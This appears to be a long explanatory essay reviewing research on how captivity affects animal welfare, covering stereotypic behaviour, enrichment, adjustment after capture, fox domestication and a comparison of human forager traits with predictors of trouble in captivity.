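Some hoofed animals, like parrots, seem to need more work for their mouths than captivity gives them. *Risk factors for stereotypic behaviour in captive ungulates* (Lewis, Parker and colleagues, 2022) compared 38 species of hoofed animals, using data on more than 15,000 individuals from farms and zoos. Browsers, which eat leaves and twigs from trees and shrubs, were among the species most at risk of stereotypic behaviour. Aberystwyth University's *Browse, graze, mate* (2022) gives camels, okapis and rhinos as examples. A survey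 cited in Cottier's *How Does Captivity Affect Wild Animals?* found at least one stereotypic behaviour in 80% of giraffes and okapis, which are both browsers.

The researchers also found that animals without constant access to food were highly prone to abnormal behaviour. A few meals of concentrated feed can meet an animal's energy needs, but they take far less chewing than hay or branches. If chewing is a behavioural need, an animal fed this way still needs to chew for hours after finishing its food. Tongue-rolling and bar-biting would then be a substitute, as damaging their feathers may be for parrots.

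Dennis Müller's team found a similar pattern in lifespans, in the analysis of 78 ruminant species that also showed the advantage of studbooks. Females of species that eat more grass in the wild lived a larger share of their species' maximum lifespan in zoos, probably because zoos have difficulty supplying browsers with fresh branches. Unlike stereotypic behaviour, a short life can result directly from an unsuitable diet, so this result does not show that browsers are frustrated.

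Promiscuous species, such as buffalo, yaks, sheep and pigs, were also at greater risk of stereotypic behaviour than others. Perhaps the sexes have less contact on farms and in zoos than they would in the wild, but comparing species cannot show this. Müller's team found that males of monogamous species lived relatively longer in zoos than other males. That is weaker evidence of a problem with captivity, because males that compete for several females also tend to die earlier in the wild.

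Leanne Proops, a researcher on the study of 38 species, concludes that hoofed animals need the right food and social organisation, while carnivores need enough space. Her summary of hoofed animals follows from the data, but her summary of carnivores is too simple, because the day-to-year travel ratio predicts pacing better than range size does.

### Comparing time budgets in zoos and the wild

Researchers can compare how animals divide their day in zoos and in the wild, and look for missing activities, instead of testing one habit at a time. Faunalytics' *Time Well Spent?*, a summary for animal advocates, describes such a study of 94 species with comparable data from both settings. If the summary is correct, the study would be the broadest test so far of captivity's effect on behaviour.

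The original paper, *What behavior is important behavior?* (2025), reports a more modest finding. The number 94 refers to activity budgets, each showing how a group of animals divided its time in one study. Twelve covered tortoises and turtles, 23 primates, 18 even-toed hoofed animals, 11 parrots and 30 carnivores. Most of the source papers covered only zoo animals or only wild ones, so the researchers pooled the budgets by taxonomic order. A difference between wild and zoo primates could therefore arise because the two sets of budgets came from different species.

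For each activity, the team calculated the difference between the wild and zoo averages and divided it by the spread of the data. On this scale, known as Hedges' g, 0.2 is a small difference and 0.8 a large one. Carnivores spent more time on reproductive behaviour in the wild (g = 0.81), but the 95% confidence interval ran from −0.07 to 1.69, so the true difference could be zero. The intervals for all the other single-order results quoted in the text also include zero. The text also has identical figures for exploration in tortoises and foraging in primates, and the primate figure has the wrong sign for the conclusion it is cited for, so at least one of the two is probably a misprint.

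The paper classes parrots and primates as inflexible, meaning that they do badly when they cannot behave as they would in the wild. In its discussion, it classes even-toed hoofed animals as fully flexible because their eighteen budgets included no abnormal behaviour. This is weak evidence, since Lewis and colleagues had data on more than 15,000 hoofed animals and found abnormal behaviour in many species. The paper acknowledges this contradiction.

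The team had enough data to compare only one species more closely, the ring-tailed lemur, using five activity budgets from the wild and four from zoos. Wild lemurs rested for 52% of the time and zoo lemurs for 33%. Wild lemurs also seemed to spend more time foraging, but none of the differences was statistically significant. The lack of significant differences fits the species' reputation for doing well in zoos, although a sample of nine budgets could easily miss a real difference.

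Even perfect time budgets would not show which differences matter. Wild animals spend time fleeing predators, and few people would count losing that as a harm. To know whether animals miss an activity, researchers need to find out whether they will work for the chance to do it or develop problems without it.

### Why group size is a poor measure of the need for company

Most parrots are highly social, yet many pet parrots rarely or never meet another member of their species. Mellor and colleagues found that neither the size of a species' feeding groups nor the habit of roosting together predicted more stereotypic behaviour or lower hatch rates, although they had expected species that live in large groups to have the most problems as pets. If anything, species with larger feeding groups damaged their feathers less, but the published table marks that result inconsistently and the researchers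 do not treat it as a finding.

This does not show that company is unimportant to parrots. Suppose that living alone makes a parrot of any species ten percentage points more likely to damage its feathers, however large that species' wild flocks are. Isolation would then harm every species, but feather damage would not vary with flock size. A comparison of species can only detect a need that is stronger in some species than in others.

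Group size may also be the wrong measure. Wild grey parrots gather in groups of up to 10,000, but they are monogamous, and no bird has close relationships with thousands of others. An isolated parrot may be missing a single partner rather than a large flock. The researchers would have preferred to compare the number and strength of social bonds, but nobody had collected these data for enough species.

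Studies of individual animals are better suited to this question. Mellor and colleagues cite research in which grey parrots that lived alone had shorter telomeres, the protective ends of chromosomes, which tend to shorten with age and stress. In primates, even the comparison between species points to a need for company. A 2013 study of zoo primates by Orr Pomerantz and colleagues found more hair-pulling in species that live in larger groups in the wild. Ranging in the wild also predicted stereotypic behaviour in these primates, as it does in carnivores.

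The different results for parrots and primates may come from where the animals lived. Nearly all pet parrots live without a natural group, whatever their species. Zoos usually keep primates in groups, but these may be large enough only for species that need few companions.

### Do intelligent species suffer more?

Mellor and colleagues found that parrot species with large brains for their body size showed more whole-body and oral stereotypic behaviour. This was the first evidence from a comparison of many species that intelligence may make captivity harder for an animal.

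Monk parakeets have established wild populations in many places where people released them, which suggests that they cope well with new surroundings, but as pets they are particularly prone to stereotypic behaviour. Blue-and-yellow macaws, whose forebrains contain more neurons than those of rhesus monkeys, are also particularly prone to it. The researchers suggest that captivity may frustrate the birds' motivation to explore and escape, bore them, or prevent their brains from developing normally.

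The study measured brain volume rather than intelligence. Birds with relatively large brains have a larger pallium, the part of the brain responsible for general thinking, and tend to be more flexible in the wild, so the measure is reasonable. But the study's other measure, the number of new feeding methods observers had reported for each species, predicted none of the problems. That count depends on how often people watch a species and what they choose to report. The team adjusted for the number of papers on each species, but the count is probably still less reliable than brain volume. Large-brained birds may also live longer, which would give them more years to develop abnormal habits, and the study did not test lifespan.

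Another possibility is that small-brained parrots suffer just as much but become apathetic instead of pacing, which a survey of stereotypic behaviour would miss. Hatch rates could have helped settle this, but brain size did not predict them. One reason the researchers still think small-brained species cope better is that domestic birds tend to have smaller brains than their wild relatives. This could be because large-brained birds bred less successfully in captivity over many generations, though people may also have selected for other traits that go with smaller brains.

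A large brain may be a disadvantage in a small cage but make little difference in a well-equipped aviary. The parrots in the study were pets, although *What behavior is important behavior?* describes them as zoo-housed. Many pet parrots live in standard cages with processed food and little contact with other parrots. None of the published studies reviewed here repeats the comparison in zoos. The researchers who studied the parrots call for similar tests in primates and cetaceans.

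Claims about elephants and whales rest instead on inference from other species. Cottier reports that Bob Jacobs, a neuroscientist at Colorado College who studies the brains of large mammals, calls their captivity "neural cruelty". Jacobs argues that the parts of the brain that control stress are similar in humans, elephants and dolphins, and that impoverished surroundings change the brains of rats and primates. He therefore expects similar changes in large mammals, although he accepts that researchers cannot put an elephant in a brain scanner.

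This argument gives good reason to suspect that a barren enclosure harms an elephant's brain. Because it starts from findings in rats and from structures that many mammals share, it gives little reason to think that intelligence makes the harm worse. To show that intelligence matters, researchers would have to find more harm in intelligent species than in less intelligent ones kept in similar conditions. Elephants and whales also have large bodies, long lives and close social ties, and most range widely, so any of these could explain their problems. The parrot study is more useful here because it compares 50 related species and takes body size into account.

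### What zoo orangutans do with their time

Orangutans are among the most intelligent animals in zoos, so they should be among the first to suffer if enclosures offer too little to do. *Wild and zoo-housed orangutans differ in how they explore objects* (Laumer, Kansal and colleagues, 2025) reports how often Sumatran orangutans handled and inspected objects for reasons other than eating or building nests. The researchers recorded more than 13,000 such events among 33 wild orangutans and 24 in four German and Swiss zoos.

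Zoo orangutans explored more often than wild ones at every age and used more varied actions. The researchers counted 123 different exploratory actions in zoos, 13 of them with tools, and 63 in the wild, three of them with tools. Part of the difference comes from the objects that zoos provide. But zoo orangutans also did more with natural objects found in both settings, so they seem to apply what they have learned from one object to another. A typical bout of exploration lasted 30 seconds in both places.

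The explanation may be spare time. Young wild orangutans explore often but almost stop at around age eight, when their mothers wean them and they have to find their own food. Zoo orangutans of that age still get all their meals from keepers, and they keep exploring. They also spend more time on the ground, where they don't need their hands to hold on to branches.

These results show that an intelligent animal need not become passive when its food is provided, and they are evidence that captivity does not always deprive it of stimulation. If the enclosure contains things to explore, an orangutan may use some of the time it would have spent foraging to investigate them, and its abilities may develop further than they would in the forest.

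The orangutan results do not show that zoo orangutans have better lives, because the researchers did not measure welfare. An animal may explore a lot because it is curious or because it has nothing better to do. A study of one species also cannot show whether intelligence raises or lowers the risk of problems. These four zoos provided enrichment regularly, and the parrot and orangutan results are compatible if intelligent animals need more stimulation than others and only some of them get it.

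### How much enrichment helps

If captive animals lack food handling, company or mental challenge, supplying these should improve their welfare. *A Metric-Based, Meta-Analytic Appraisal of Environmental Enrichment Efficacy in Captive Primates* assessed how often this works in 55 primate species, using 248 enrichment protocols from 172 papers. For each outcome a study measured, such as aggression or stress hormones, the researchers gave 1 point for a significant improvement, −1 for a significant deterioration and 0 for anything else. A protocol's score was the average of these points.

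Suppose a new feeder reduces abnormal behaviour and increases friendly contact, leaves activity unchanged and makes the animals more aggressive. The points are 1, 1, 0 and −1, which average to a score of 0.25. The average score across all protocols was 0.22, so improvements outnumbered deteriorations by about 22 per 100 outcomes. Enrichment helps primates on balance, but most measured outcomes do not clearly improve.

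| Type of enrichment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Training | 0.35 |
| Mental tasks | 0.31 |
| Feeding | 0.30 |
| Changes to the enclosure | 0.26 |
| Things to look at | 0.25 |
| Company of other primates | 0.21 |
| Smells | 0.11 |
| Objects | 0.09 |
| Sounds | 0.02 |
| Contact with people, other than training | −0.11 |

The highest-scoring types mostly let the animal do something that produces a result, such as food. Sounds and smells have no consequences, and animals soon get used to them. Objects also score poorly, partly because primates lose interest in them, though chimpanzees stay interested longer in objects they can take apart. This fits the evidence from parrots that animals benefit from activities such as handling food, not simply from having more things in the cage.

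Mental tasks and feeding scored almost the same, and many feeding devices are also puzzles, so the results do not show whether primates miss thinking more than foraging. The negative score for contact with people comes from only three protocols, two of which had positive scores, so it is weak evidence about human company in general.

Enrichment helped primates that lived alone more than those in groups (0.30 compared with 0.18). An isolated monkey probably has more unmet needs, and a toy or puzzle may make up for some of them. This is indirect evidence that company matters. Results from primates caged alone may therefore overstate what enrichment can do for a group in a zoo.

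The scores are rough. They show whether an outcome changed significantly but not by how much, so a large reduction in self-biting and a slight one receive the same point. A real improvement in three monkeys may score 0 because the sample is too small to reach significance. Differences between types of enrichment were only just significant in one of the two statistical models (p = 0.045) and not significant in the other (p = 0.205). The highest average by housing, 0.51, came from studies that did not state whether the animals lived alone or in groups, which suggests that poor reporting and favourable results may go together. Very few papers reported that enrichment made welfare worse, but in three case reports, primates swallowed enrichment materials, developed blocked or perforated intestines, and had to be put down.

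Average scores also hide differences between species. In one study, the same feeding devices reduced stereotypic behaviour in brown lemurs but increased it in Mona monkeys. A keeper who gives a puzzle feeder to a new species therefore needs to record the animals' behaviour before and after, even if the feeder worked well for another species.

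## Flexibility, tolerance of people and change over generations

Enrichment can make an enclosure suit its animals better, but a good fit can also come from the animals themselves. A species may arrive with useful traits, such as a broad diet or little fear of people. Individual animals may adjust over weeks or years. Selection may also change the population, because some animals survive and leave more young than others. Each of these can result in calm animals that breed well, so a keeper who looks only at the present group can't tell which happened or what harm the animals suffered in the process.

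### Species that already live alongside people

Sparrows, rats and pigeons tolerate noise, strange food and people at close range, so they seem likely to cope with cages too. Georgia Mason and colleagues made this argument in *Plastic animals in cages* (2013). Captivity brings animals closer to people, restricts their natural behaviour and often changes their climate. A growing town or a move to a new continent can do the same. Behavioural flexibility should help in all these places, and species without it could struggle in zoos as well as in the wild.

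The best evidence that species living near people tend to succeed in new places comes from invasive species. Jeschke and Strayer (2006), in *Determinants of vertebrate invasion success in Europe and North America*, examined all 2,362 freshwater fish, mammals and birds native to either continent. They tracked whether people introduced each species to a new continent, whether it established a population there, and whether that population spread. Of the 20 factors they tested, propagule pressure and human affiliation predicted success best. Propagule pressure is roughly how often people introduce a species and in what numbers. Human affiliation means that people keep the species as livestock or pets, or that it lives around their settlements.

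People probably release pets and livestock more often than other animals, but this doesn't seem to explain the whole effect, because affiliation with people still predicted success after the analysis accounted for the number of introductions. Game animals also show that introductions alone are not enough. The species hunters favoured were much more likely than others to reach a new continent, but tended to be less likely to establish themselves and spread.

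These results concern animals living outside captivity. They also can't show that some trait of wild animals causes success both with people and on new continents, because the affiliated species include livestock and pets, which people have already bred for generations. Jeschke and Strayer (2008), in *Are threat status and invasion success two sides of the same coin?*, compared 1,813 fish and bird species and found that invasive and threatened species don't simply have opposite traits. This suggests that no single scale of flexibility decides how species cope with human change, since the two groups should then be opposites.

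Mason's team tested a more direct link, between whether a species is kept in captivity and how likely it is to establish itself when people move it to a new natural habitat. But a species' presence in captivity is a poor measure of its welfare. Zoos keep polar bears, for example, even though the bears pace.

A rougher check is how invasive species fare when people catch and cage them. Fischer and Romero's review of newly captured animals includes several such species.

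| Species | After capture |
|---|---|
| Cane toad | Stress hormones peaked after four or five days and neared the wild level within two weeks |
| European rabbit | Weight fell by the second week, then rose and levelled off by the fourth |
| European starling | Heart rate fell to the level of long-term captives within a day, but the birds hardly reacted to sudden noise for at least ten days |
| House sparrow | Lost weight in the first week, needed nearly five weeks to regain it in one study, and does not breed readily in captivity |
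| Brown treesnake | Males had underdeveloped testes after four to eight weeks |

The house sparrow is the most awkward case for the theory, because few wild birds live closer to people. In *The use of α- or β-blockers to ameliorate the chronic stress*, 21 of 24 newly caged sparrows lost weight in the first week, and the average loss was 11% of body mass. Sparrows' tolerance of people may depend on being able to fly away, which a cage prevents. Curve-billed thrashers, a North American songbird, were in better condition at capture if they came from cities rather than the desert, but this difference had disappeared after 80 days in captivity. A proper test of the theory would compare invasive species with close relatives that have not spread, and neither example does this.

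### Bold animals and bored ones

Individuals of the same species also differ in how readily they approach unfamiliar things or people, which is called boldness, and in how strongly their bodies react to a threat. Researchers measured this physical reaction in rock pigeons by handling each bird in a standard way and recording its level of corticosterone, the main stress hormone in birds. *Does the stress response predict the ability of wild birds to adjust* reports that this response predicted how well a pigeon kept its weight in captivity. Most of the birds lost weight for two days and then gradually regained it.

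A strong reaction to danger can be useful in the wild. Fischer and Romero cite a study in which saddlebacks, a New Zealand bird, were more likely to survive after release if they had a strong hormonal response. Boldness probably involves a similar trade-off, since an animal that walks up to its keeper for food may also walk up to a predator.

Flexibility could cause problems even in a safe enclosure. *Plastic animals in cages* describes captivity as safer than most changes people make to wild habitats, but also more monotonous. A flexible animal may accept the new food quickly, learn the routine and explore the whole enclosure, and then have nothing new to discover. If this is right, flexible species should have fewer problems than others in the first weeks and more in later years.

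Researchers don't seem to have tested that prediction about timing. The parrot survey doesn't resolve the question either, since species with larger brains showed more stereotypic behaviour but those that fed more inventively did not. Hediger's proposal that fearful species do worst also doesn't seem to have been tested on the scale of the carnivore studies.

### What made some species domesticable

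People have been trying to keep wild animals for thousands of years, and their successes might reveal which traits matter. In 1865 the English scientist Francis Galton listed six conditions for domestication. The animals had to be hardy, have an inborn liking for people, love comfort, be useful, breed freely and be easy to tend.

In *Guns, Germs, and Steel* (1997), the geographer Jared Diamond counted 148 species of large wild mammals that eat plants or a mixed diet, of which people had domesticated only 14. He argued that a species had to meet all six of these conditions to be domesticated: eat food that people can easily supply, grow quickly, breed in captivity, have a manageable temper, not panic in an enclosure, and live in groups with a rank order that a human can take over.

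Some of these conditions could help explain domestication, because a biologist can record what a wild animal eats, how fast it grows and whether it lives in a herd without knowing whether it was ever domesticated. Other conditions come close to restating the result. Saying that people failed to domesticate an animal because it would not breed in captivity leaves open why it would not breed. Cheetahs are one of Diamond's examples, but modern zoos do breed them, so the obstacle was partly the way people kept them.

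Temper is hard to judge fairly because the ancestors of farm animals have mostly disappeared or changed. Zebras seem unmanageable next to domestic horses, but people have bred horses for thousands of years. The aurochs, the extinct wild ancestor of cattle, was also large and dangerous. A fair test would score wild species on each trait without considering their later history. It would also have to account for shared ancestry, since all 14 of Diamond's successes are hoofed animals and five are cattle or buffalo.

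Even a good explanation of domestication would not help zoos choose which species to keep, because an animal's usefulness to farmers does not affect its welfare. Wolves became dogs, for example, yet Bandeli and colleagues expect wolves to pace in zoos because they move around so much in the wild.

### How long newly captured animals take to settle

Individual animals can adjust even if their species has no obvious advantage. The most informative studies in Fischer and Romero's review measured stress hormones several times after capture. In 16 of these 38 studies, the hormones rose at first and then returned to the wild level. In 12 they rose and stayed high, and in most of the rest they fell below the wild level or did not change.

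Recovery time varied greatly between species. Stress hormone levels approached normal after about four days in mouse lemurs, 25 days in Fijian ground frogs, four weeks in a species of skink and seven weeks in chacma baboons. They were still raised after 80 days in curve-billed thrashers and after four months in garter snakes. Spider monkeys and African wild dogs in long-term captivity also had higher levels than wild ones, although some of them may have grown up in captivity. Fischer and Romero conclude that some species may never fully adjust, but levels that were still raised when a study ended may have fallen later.

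Laboratories often give wild-caught animals about two weeks to get used to their cages. The review found the fewest reports of raised hormone levels at around that time, and more in animals held for longer. A researcher who checks only at two weeks may therefore overestimate how well the animals have adjusted.

Animals can also have normal hormone levels and still show other signs of strain. In African green monkeys, cortisol approached the level in wild monkeys within two days, but after 45 days the adrenal glands had almost doubled in mass. In the sparrow experiment, birds given the drug propranolol had no rise in corticosterone, but their weight loss did not differ significantly from the other birds'.

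Breeding seems to suffer more often than weight. In 17 of 23 studies of recently captured animals, captivity reduced reproductive capacity, which researchers measured through sex hormones, sperm, eggs or the size of reproductive organs. Water frogs were affected within three days, and jack mackerel still had problems after a year. Armadillos showed no change in testosterone over up to three years. The review found no obvious pattern among broad groups of animals.

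Some adjustments to captivity may weaken other abilities. Mountain chickadees store food and have to remember where they put it. After four months in captivity, their hippocampus, which they use for this, was much smaller, even in birds given memory tasks. The researchers don't know whether such a bird feels worse, but it might find less of its stored food after release.

Whether an animal settles also depends on its housing. Brushtail possums caged alone developed infections and lost weight, and some died. All three problems stopped when keepers housed the possums in groups. Some species that appear unable to adjust to captivity may have been kept in unsuitable housing.

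### Born in captivity or taken from the wild

An animal born in a zoo avoids capture and knows no other life, so in some ways it has an easier time than one from the wild. *Plastic animals in cages* reports that animals reared in captivity can have smaller stress responses than wild-caught adults after just one generation. One generation is too short for much genetic change, so the likely cause is that captive-reared animals grow up used to people.

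Pacing and similar behaviour show the opposite pattern. Jayne (2013) describes a meta-analysis of captive mammals by Mason. Wild-reared animals had less stereotypic behaviour than captive-bred ones in nearly all cases, whether they had been caught as juveniles or as adults. Experiments with parrots have given similar results.

Growing up in the wild may protect an animal by giving its brain varied experience at the right age. Mason's team suggests something like this, noting that captive-reared animals are prone to reduced flexibility and sometimes breed poorly. But capture and transport may also kill the animals least able to cope, leaving a wild-caught group that is tougher than average. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to count every animal from the moment of capture. Courtney Jones, Munn and Byrne point out in *Effects of captivity on house mice behaviour in a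 novel environment* that direct comparisons of any kind are uncommon.

Elephants fit neither pattern neatly. Asian elephants born in European zoos died younger than imported ones, but in Burma's timber camps, wild-caught elephants did worse than captive-born ones. The violence of the capture and the quality of life in the first years both seem to matter, and which matters more probably depends on the place.

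### Foxes bred for tameness

Selection can change animals more than learning can, because its effects build up over generations. In the best-known demonstration, the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began breeding silver foxes, a dark form of the red fox, for tameness in 1959. According to *Geometric morphometric investigation of craniofacial morphological change in domesticated silver foxes*, he started with 30 males and 100 females from fur farms. His team bred only from foxes that were friendly towards a human experimenter, for instance those that whined and wagged their tails. About 5% of males and 20% of females became parents in each generation. The team occasionally brought in foxes from other farms to limit inbreeding.

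A standard formula shows why such strict selection works quickly:

R = h²S

S is the difference between the average parent and the average animal in the population. The heritability, h², is the share of the variation in a trait that comes from genetic differences parents can pass on. R is the change in the average from one generation to the next.

If tameness follows a bell curve, the tamest 5% of males average 2.06 standard deviations above the mean and the tamest 20% of females average 1.40, so S is about 1.73. If we assume a heritability of 0.2, each generation would be 0.35 standard deviations tamer than the last. After ten generations, the average fox would be about 3.5 standard deviations tamer than the average founder, and tamer than over 99.9% of all founders. Real progress would be slower, because selection reduces genetic variation and the foxes from other farms would dilute the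 gains.

The Scientist's *Famous Fox Domestication Experiment Challenged* reports that within only ten generations, the foxes sought out people and licked their hands and faces. Some also developed floppy ears, curled tails and spotted coats, traits also found in dogs and other domestic animals. *Being a Dog*, a review of dog domestication, reports that the tame foxes had much less cortisol in their blood than unselected foxes, and less reactive adrenal glands.

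The main dispute is about where the founding foxes came from. In *The History of Farm Foxes Undermines the Animal Domestication Syndrome*, Lord, Larson and colleagues (2019) used historical records and genetic analysis to trace them to fur farms in eastern Canada. *Fear and Foxes* notes that breeders on Prince Edward Island had fine-furred foxes that could reproduce in captivity, and that these foxes contributed to the Russian fur industry. A 1922 photograph shows a farmer there holding an apparently tame silver fox in his arms.

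Elinor Karlsson, a co-author of the 2019 paper, told Science News that the traits were "actually preexisting in the population" (*Russian foxes bred for tameness may not be the domestication story*). Lyudmila Trut, who has worked on the experiment from the start, disputes this but accepts that some of the farm foxes, under 10%, were not very fearful or aggressive.

Much of the argument is about whether selection for tameness reliably produces a set of physical traits, including changes to the ears and tail. Lord's team doubts that it does. ScienceAlert reports that the critics don't deny that Belyaev bred tamer foxes. A reply, *Defining the Domestication Syndrome*, accepts some of the team's points about the foxes' origins but argues that the team's criteria for a domestication trait are too strict.

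Belyaev's ten-generation experiment began with foxes whose ancestors had already survived and bred on farms for decades. It therefore shows how quickly farm foxes can become friendly. Wild foxes would take longer to adapt to cages, but how long is unknown. Red foxes may also have been an easy species to start with, since they cover their small home ranges every day and don't move on to new areas like wolves or polar bears.

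Selection for tameness reduces fear of people but does not necessarily remove other problems. American mink still pace after many generations of breeding on fur farms. Rose, Azogu-Sepe and colleagues (2026) add in *Advancing evidence-informed practice in modern zoos* that domestication can itself harm welfare through extreme growth, lower fertility or shortened skulls.

### Changes that nobody planned

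Rose and colleagues argue that domestication starts as soon as animals move into captivity and breed, whether or not anyone intends it. Nervous animals may fail to mate or neglect their young, so calm ones produce more of the next generation. Predators no longer kill careless animals, and vets save animals that would have died in the wild.

This kind of selection is usually much weaker than Belyaev's. If the calmest 80% of animals breed, they average only 0.35 standard deviations above the mean for calmness, so with the same heritability of 0.2 the average shifts by 0.07 standard deviations per generation. At that rate, it would take about 50 generations to go as far as the fox calculation did in ten. That is a few decades for a mouse-sized animal and more than a thousand years for an elephant.

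Few researchers have studied this process in zoos, so much of the evidence comes from farms and laboratories. *Long-term impacts of captivity on skull morphology and endocranial volume* (Scicluna, Parrott and colleagues, 2025) compares the skulls of 108 fat-tailed dunnarts from a university colony with those of 93 from the wild. The dunnart is an insect-eating Australian marsupial that weighs 15 to 20 grams. The colony descended from animals caught in the 1960s, with occasional additions from the wild.

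The captive dunnarts had shorter, wider skulls than wild ones. The bones at the top of the skull had not fully closed in 78% of the captive animals, compared with 32% of the wild ones. The space inside the skull was 3.8% larger on average, although the researchers had expected smaller brains. Most measurements also varied less in the colony.

Selection could have caused these differences, but diet could have too. The colony lived mainly on softened cat food, with live insects three times a week, and chewing affects how a skull grows. The wild skulls came from museums and had been collected over a wide area, which could explain why they varied more. Isolating genetic change would require raising young from wild and captive parents on the same diet.

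In *How domestication, feralization and experience-dependent plasticity affect brain size variation*, Cucchi, Neaux and colleagues (2024) examined how captivity affects wild boars within one lifetime. The study included 22 boars caught at six months old and raised to 25 months, twelve in an enclosure of 3,000 square metres and ten in a stall of 100. Their median brain volume was 6% larger than that of hunted wild boars, but the difference was not statistically significant. Brain growth did not differ between the enclosure and the stall. The researchers had expected an undemanding life to shrink the boars' brains.

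Domestic pigs, by contrast, had brains about 18% smaller than wild boar when the team left out the captive boars and a small Corsican breed. Earlier estimates of the reduction were 30% to 40%. If confinement doesn't shrink a boar's brain during its life, the difference probably built up over generations, perhaps because farmers bred pigs for fast growth and large litters. The samples were small, though, and the differences between hunted boar and individual breeds were not significant.

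Feral pigs in Australia, whose ancestors arrived in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, did not regain the larger brains of their wild relatives after returning to the wild. Their brains were still about 14% smaller than those of wild boar. The team thinks drought and scarce food may have favoured small brains there. Changes that arise in zoo animals may likewise not reverse after the animals are released.

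### When only the well-suited remain

A population that has adapted through selection can give a misleading impression of captivity. In an invented example, a zoo captures 100 wild animals, 30 calm and 70 fearful. Young animals take after their parents. Each calm animal leaves two surviving young on average, and each fearful one leaves half as many as it needs to replace itself.

| Generation | Calm | Fearful | Share that are calm |
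|---|---|---|---|
| Captured animals | 30 | 70 | 30% |
| First born in the zoo | 60 | 35 | 63% |
| Second | 120 | about 18 | 87% |
| Third | 240 | about 9 | 96% |

In this example, an inspector who visits the third generation will find that nearly all the animals are calm and breed well, although no animal became calmer during its life. The average improved because the fearful animals died early, failed to breed or lost their young. Measurements of the animals alive at the inspection don't include those losses.

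The same problem affects comparisons between species. A zoo whose gentle lemurs all die may stop keeping them, so a later survey will mostly include species that survived earlier attempts.

If the third generation in captivity fares well, those animals' welfare is real, but it doesn't show that the enclosure would suit newcomers from the wild or that it suited the founders. To find out, researchers need records of what happened to every founder, including those that left no descendants.

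## Human traits compared with the traits that predict trouble

Nobody has bred people for life in an enclosure, so someone entering custody, where others would provide for them and limit how they live, would resemble a newly captured wild animal more than its well-adapted descendants. A zoo that takes on an unfamiliar species can look up how it lives in the wild and check for traits that predict trouble, and a researcher can do the same for people.

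It is hard to decide what counts as the wild for a species that mostly lives in towns. Hunter-gatherers are the usual choice, because people lived by foraging for most of human history. Present-day foragers still find their own food over large areas, as the animals in the field studies do, although their ways of life vary greatly and have changed over time.

| Trait | Human value | Prediction for custody | Animal evidence |
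|---|---|---|---|
| Pace of life | Very slow; foragers who reach adulthood most often die at about 72 | Few extra years of life | Good in mammals, though old husbandry explains part of it |
| Ranging | Day-to-year travel ratio of about 0.06 in the Hadza | Trouble | Fairly convincing for pacing in carnivores |
| Food handling | Much work by hand, but under 5% of the day spent eating | Unclear | Moderate in parrots and hoofed animals |
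| Relative brain size | Brain about three times as heavy as a chimpanzee's | Trouble | One survey of 50 parrot species |
| Sociality | Camps of a few dozen people, with close ties | Trouble for anyone kept alone | Mixed between species, better within them |
| Flexibility | Very wide diet; lives in almost every land habitat | Ease | Indirect, mostly from invasive species |
| Tolerance of others | Lives calmly among strangers | Ease | Strong in farm foxes, little tested across species |

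### A slow life that has already become longer

Humans are among the slowest-living mammals. Gurven and Kaplan (2007), in *Longevity Among Hunter-Gatherers*, found that foragers who survive childhood most often die at around 72 and only about 1% of young adults die each year. If people followed the pattern of the 59 zoo mammals, protection would do little to lengthen a forager's life.

Species that mature late and live long can still gain a great deal from clean water, medicine and reliable food. Polar bears and dolphins did when zoos and aquariums improved, and humans have too. Burger, Baudisch and Vaupel (2012), in *Human mortality improvement in evolutionary context*, calculated that a hunter-gatherer aged 30 is as likely to die within a year as a Japanese person aged 72. But people in rich countries already have clean water, medicine and reliable food, so a keeper could add much less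 to their lives.

A keeper could still shorten human lives. An adult's risk of death doubles roughly every eight years, so anything that doubled that risk at every age would take about eight years off a person's life.

### How far foragers travel

The best data on how foragers move come from the Hadza of northern Tanzania. *Gendered movement ecology and landscape use in Hadza hunter-gatherers* (Wood, Harris and colleagues, 2021) reports GPS data from 179 people in camps where wild food supplied at least 90% of the calories. Women walked an average of 7.6 kilometres a day and men 12.9. *Beyond the here and now* (Wood, Raichlen and colleagues, 2024) reports an average of 11 kilometres a day for adults aged 18 to 50.

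For the yearly range, Kelly (2013), in *The Lifeways of Hunter-Gatherers*, lists an area of 2,520 square kilometres. A circle of that size has a circumference of about 178 kilometres, so the day-to-year travel ratio is

11 / 178 = 0.06

This ratio places the Hadza between giant pandas (0.04) and wolves (0.08). It is 0.04 for Hadza women and 0.07 for men. Bandeli and colleagues expect pandas and wolves to struggle in captivity, but neither was among the 19 species in their analysis of pacing, so a similar ratio is not evidence of a similar outcome.

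The area is the least reliable number in this calculation. Kelly warns that such figures are hard to obtain and often rest on indirect references in old accounts. The area is also for a group, and one person may use only part of it. Someone who used a fifth would have a ratio of about 0.14. A second entry for the Hadza in the same table gives an area of only 78 square kilometres, but this is probably a distance in the wrong column, because the entry also gives an average of 6.5 camp moves a year and 11 to 12 kilometres per move, and 6.5 times 12 is 78. If the figure were an area, it would raise the ratio to 0.35, about the same as a mink's.

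Other foraging peoples use much larger or smaller areas. The next table combines Kelly's figures with an assumed daily walking distance of 11 kilometres for everyone. *Physiography, foraging mobility, and the first peopling of Sahul* gives 2 to 15 kilometres as the usual range for daily foraging trips from camp, so the assumption could be quite inaccurate for any one people.

| People | Yearly area (km²) | Camp moves a year | Approximate travel ratio |
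|---|---|---|---|
| Netsilik Inuit (Arctic Canada) | 6,000 | 14 | 0.04 |
| Hadza (Tanzania) | 2,520 | 27 | 0.06 |
| G/wi (Botswana) | 906 | 17 | 0.10 |
| Aka (central Africa) | 400 | 8 | 0.16 |
| Hill Pandaram (southern India) | 80 | 45 | 0.35 |

The ratio is a stand-in for how itinerant a life is, and the Hill Pandaram show that it can fail for people. By this measure they are as settled as mink, yet they move camp about every eight days. Each move is only about four kilometres, so they relocate often but stay within a small area.

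Counting camp moves is more direct, and by that measure many foragers are clearly itinerant. The Nukak of the Colombian Amazon move 70 to 80 times a year. Others, including some fishing peoples of the Pacific coast of North America, hardly move at all. The counts are rough because observers differ on whether to include overnight stops.

### Whether people need to move

Foragers usually move because food runs low. Kelly explains this with the marginal value theorem, a model from ecology. As people pick the berries near camp, each hour of picking yields less than the last. They do best to leave when the yield falls to the average for the whole area, counting travel time. This happens well before the berries run out. If the food near camp never ran low, foragers in this model would have no reason to leave.

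*The ecological and evolutionary energetics of hunter-gatherer residential mobility* (Hamilton, Lobo and colleagues, 2016) found that hunter-gatherers' camp moves add up to about 160 to 175 kilometres a year on average, close to the expected migration distance for a 60-kilogram mammal. It describes moving as so demanding that animals move as little as possible. Foragers often settle where food is plentiful and predictable, particularly on coasts.

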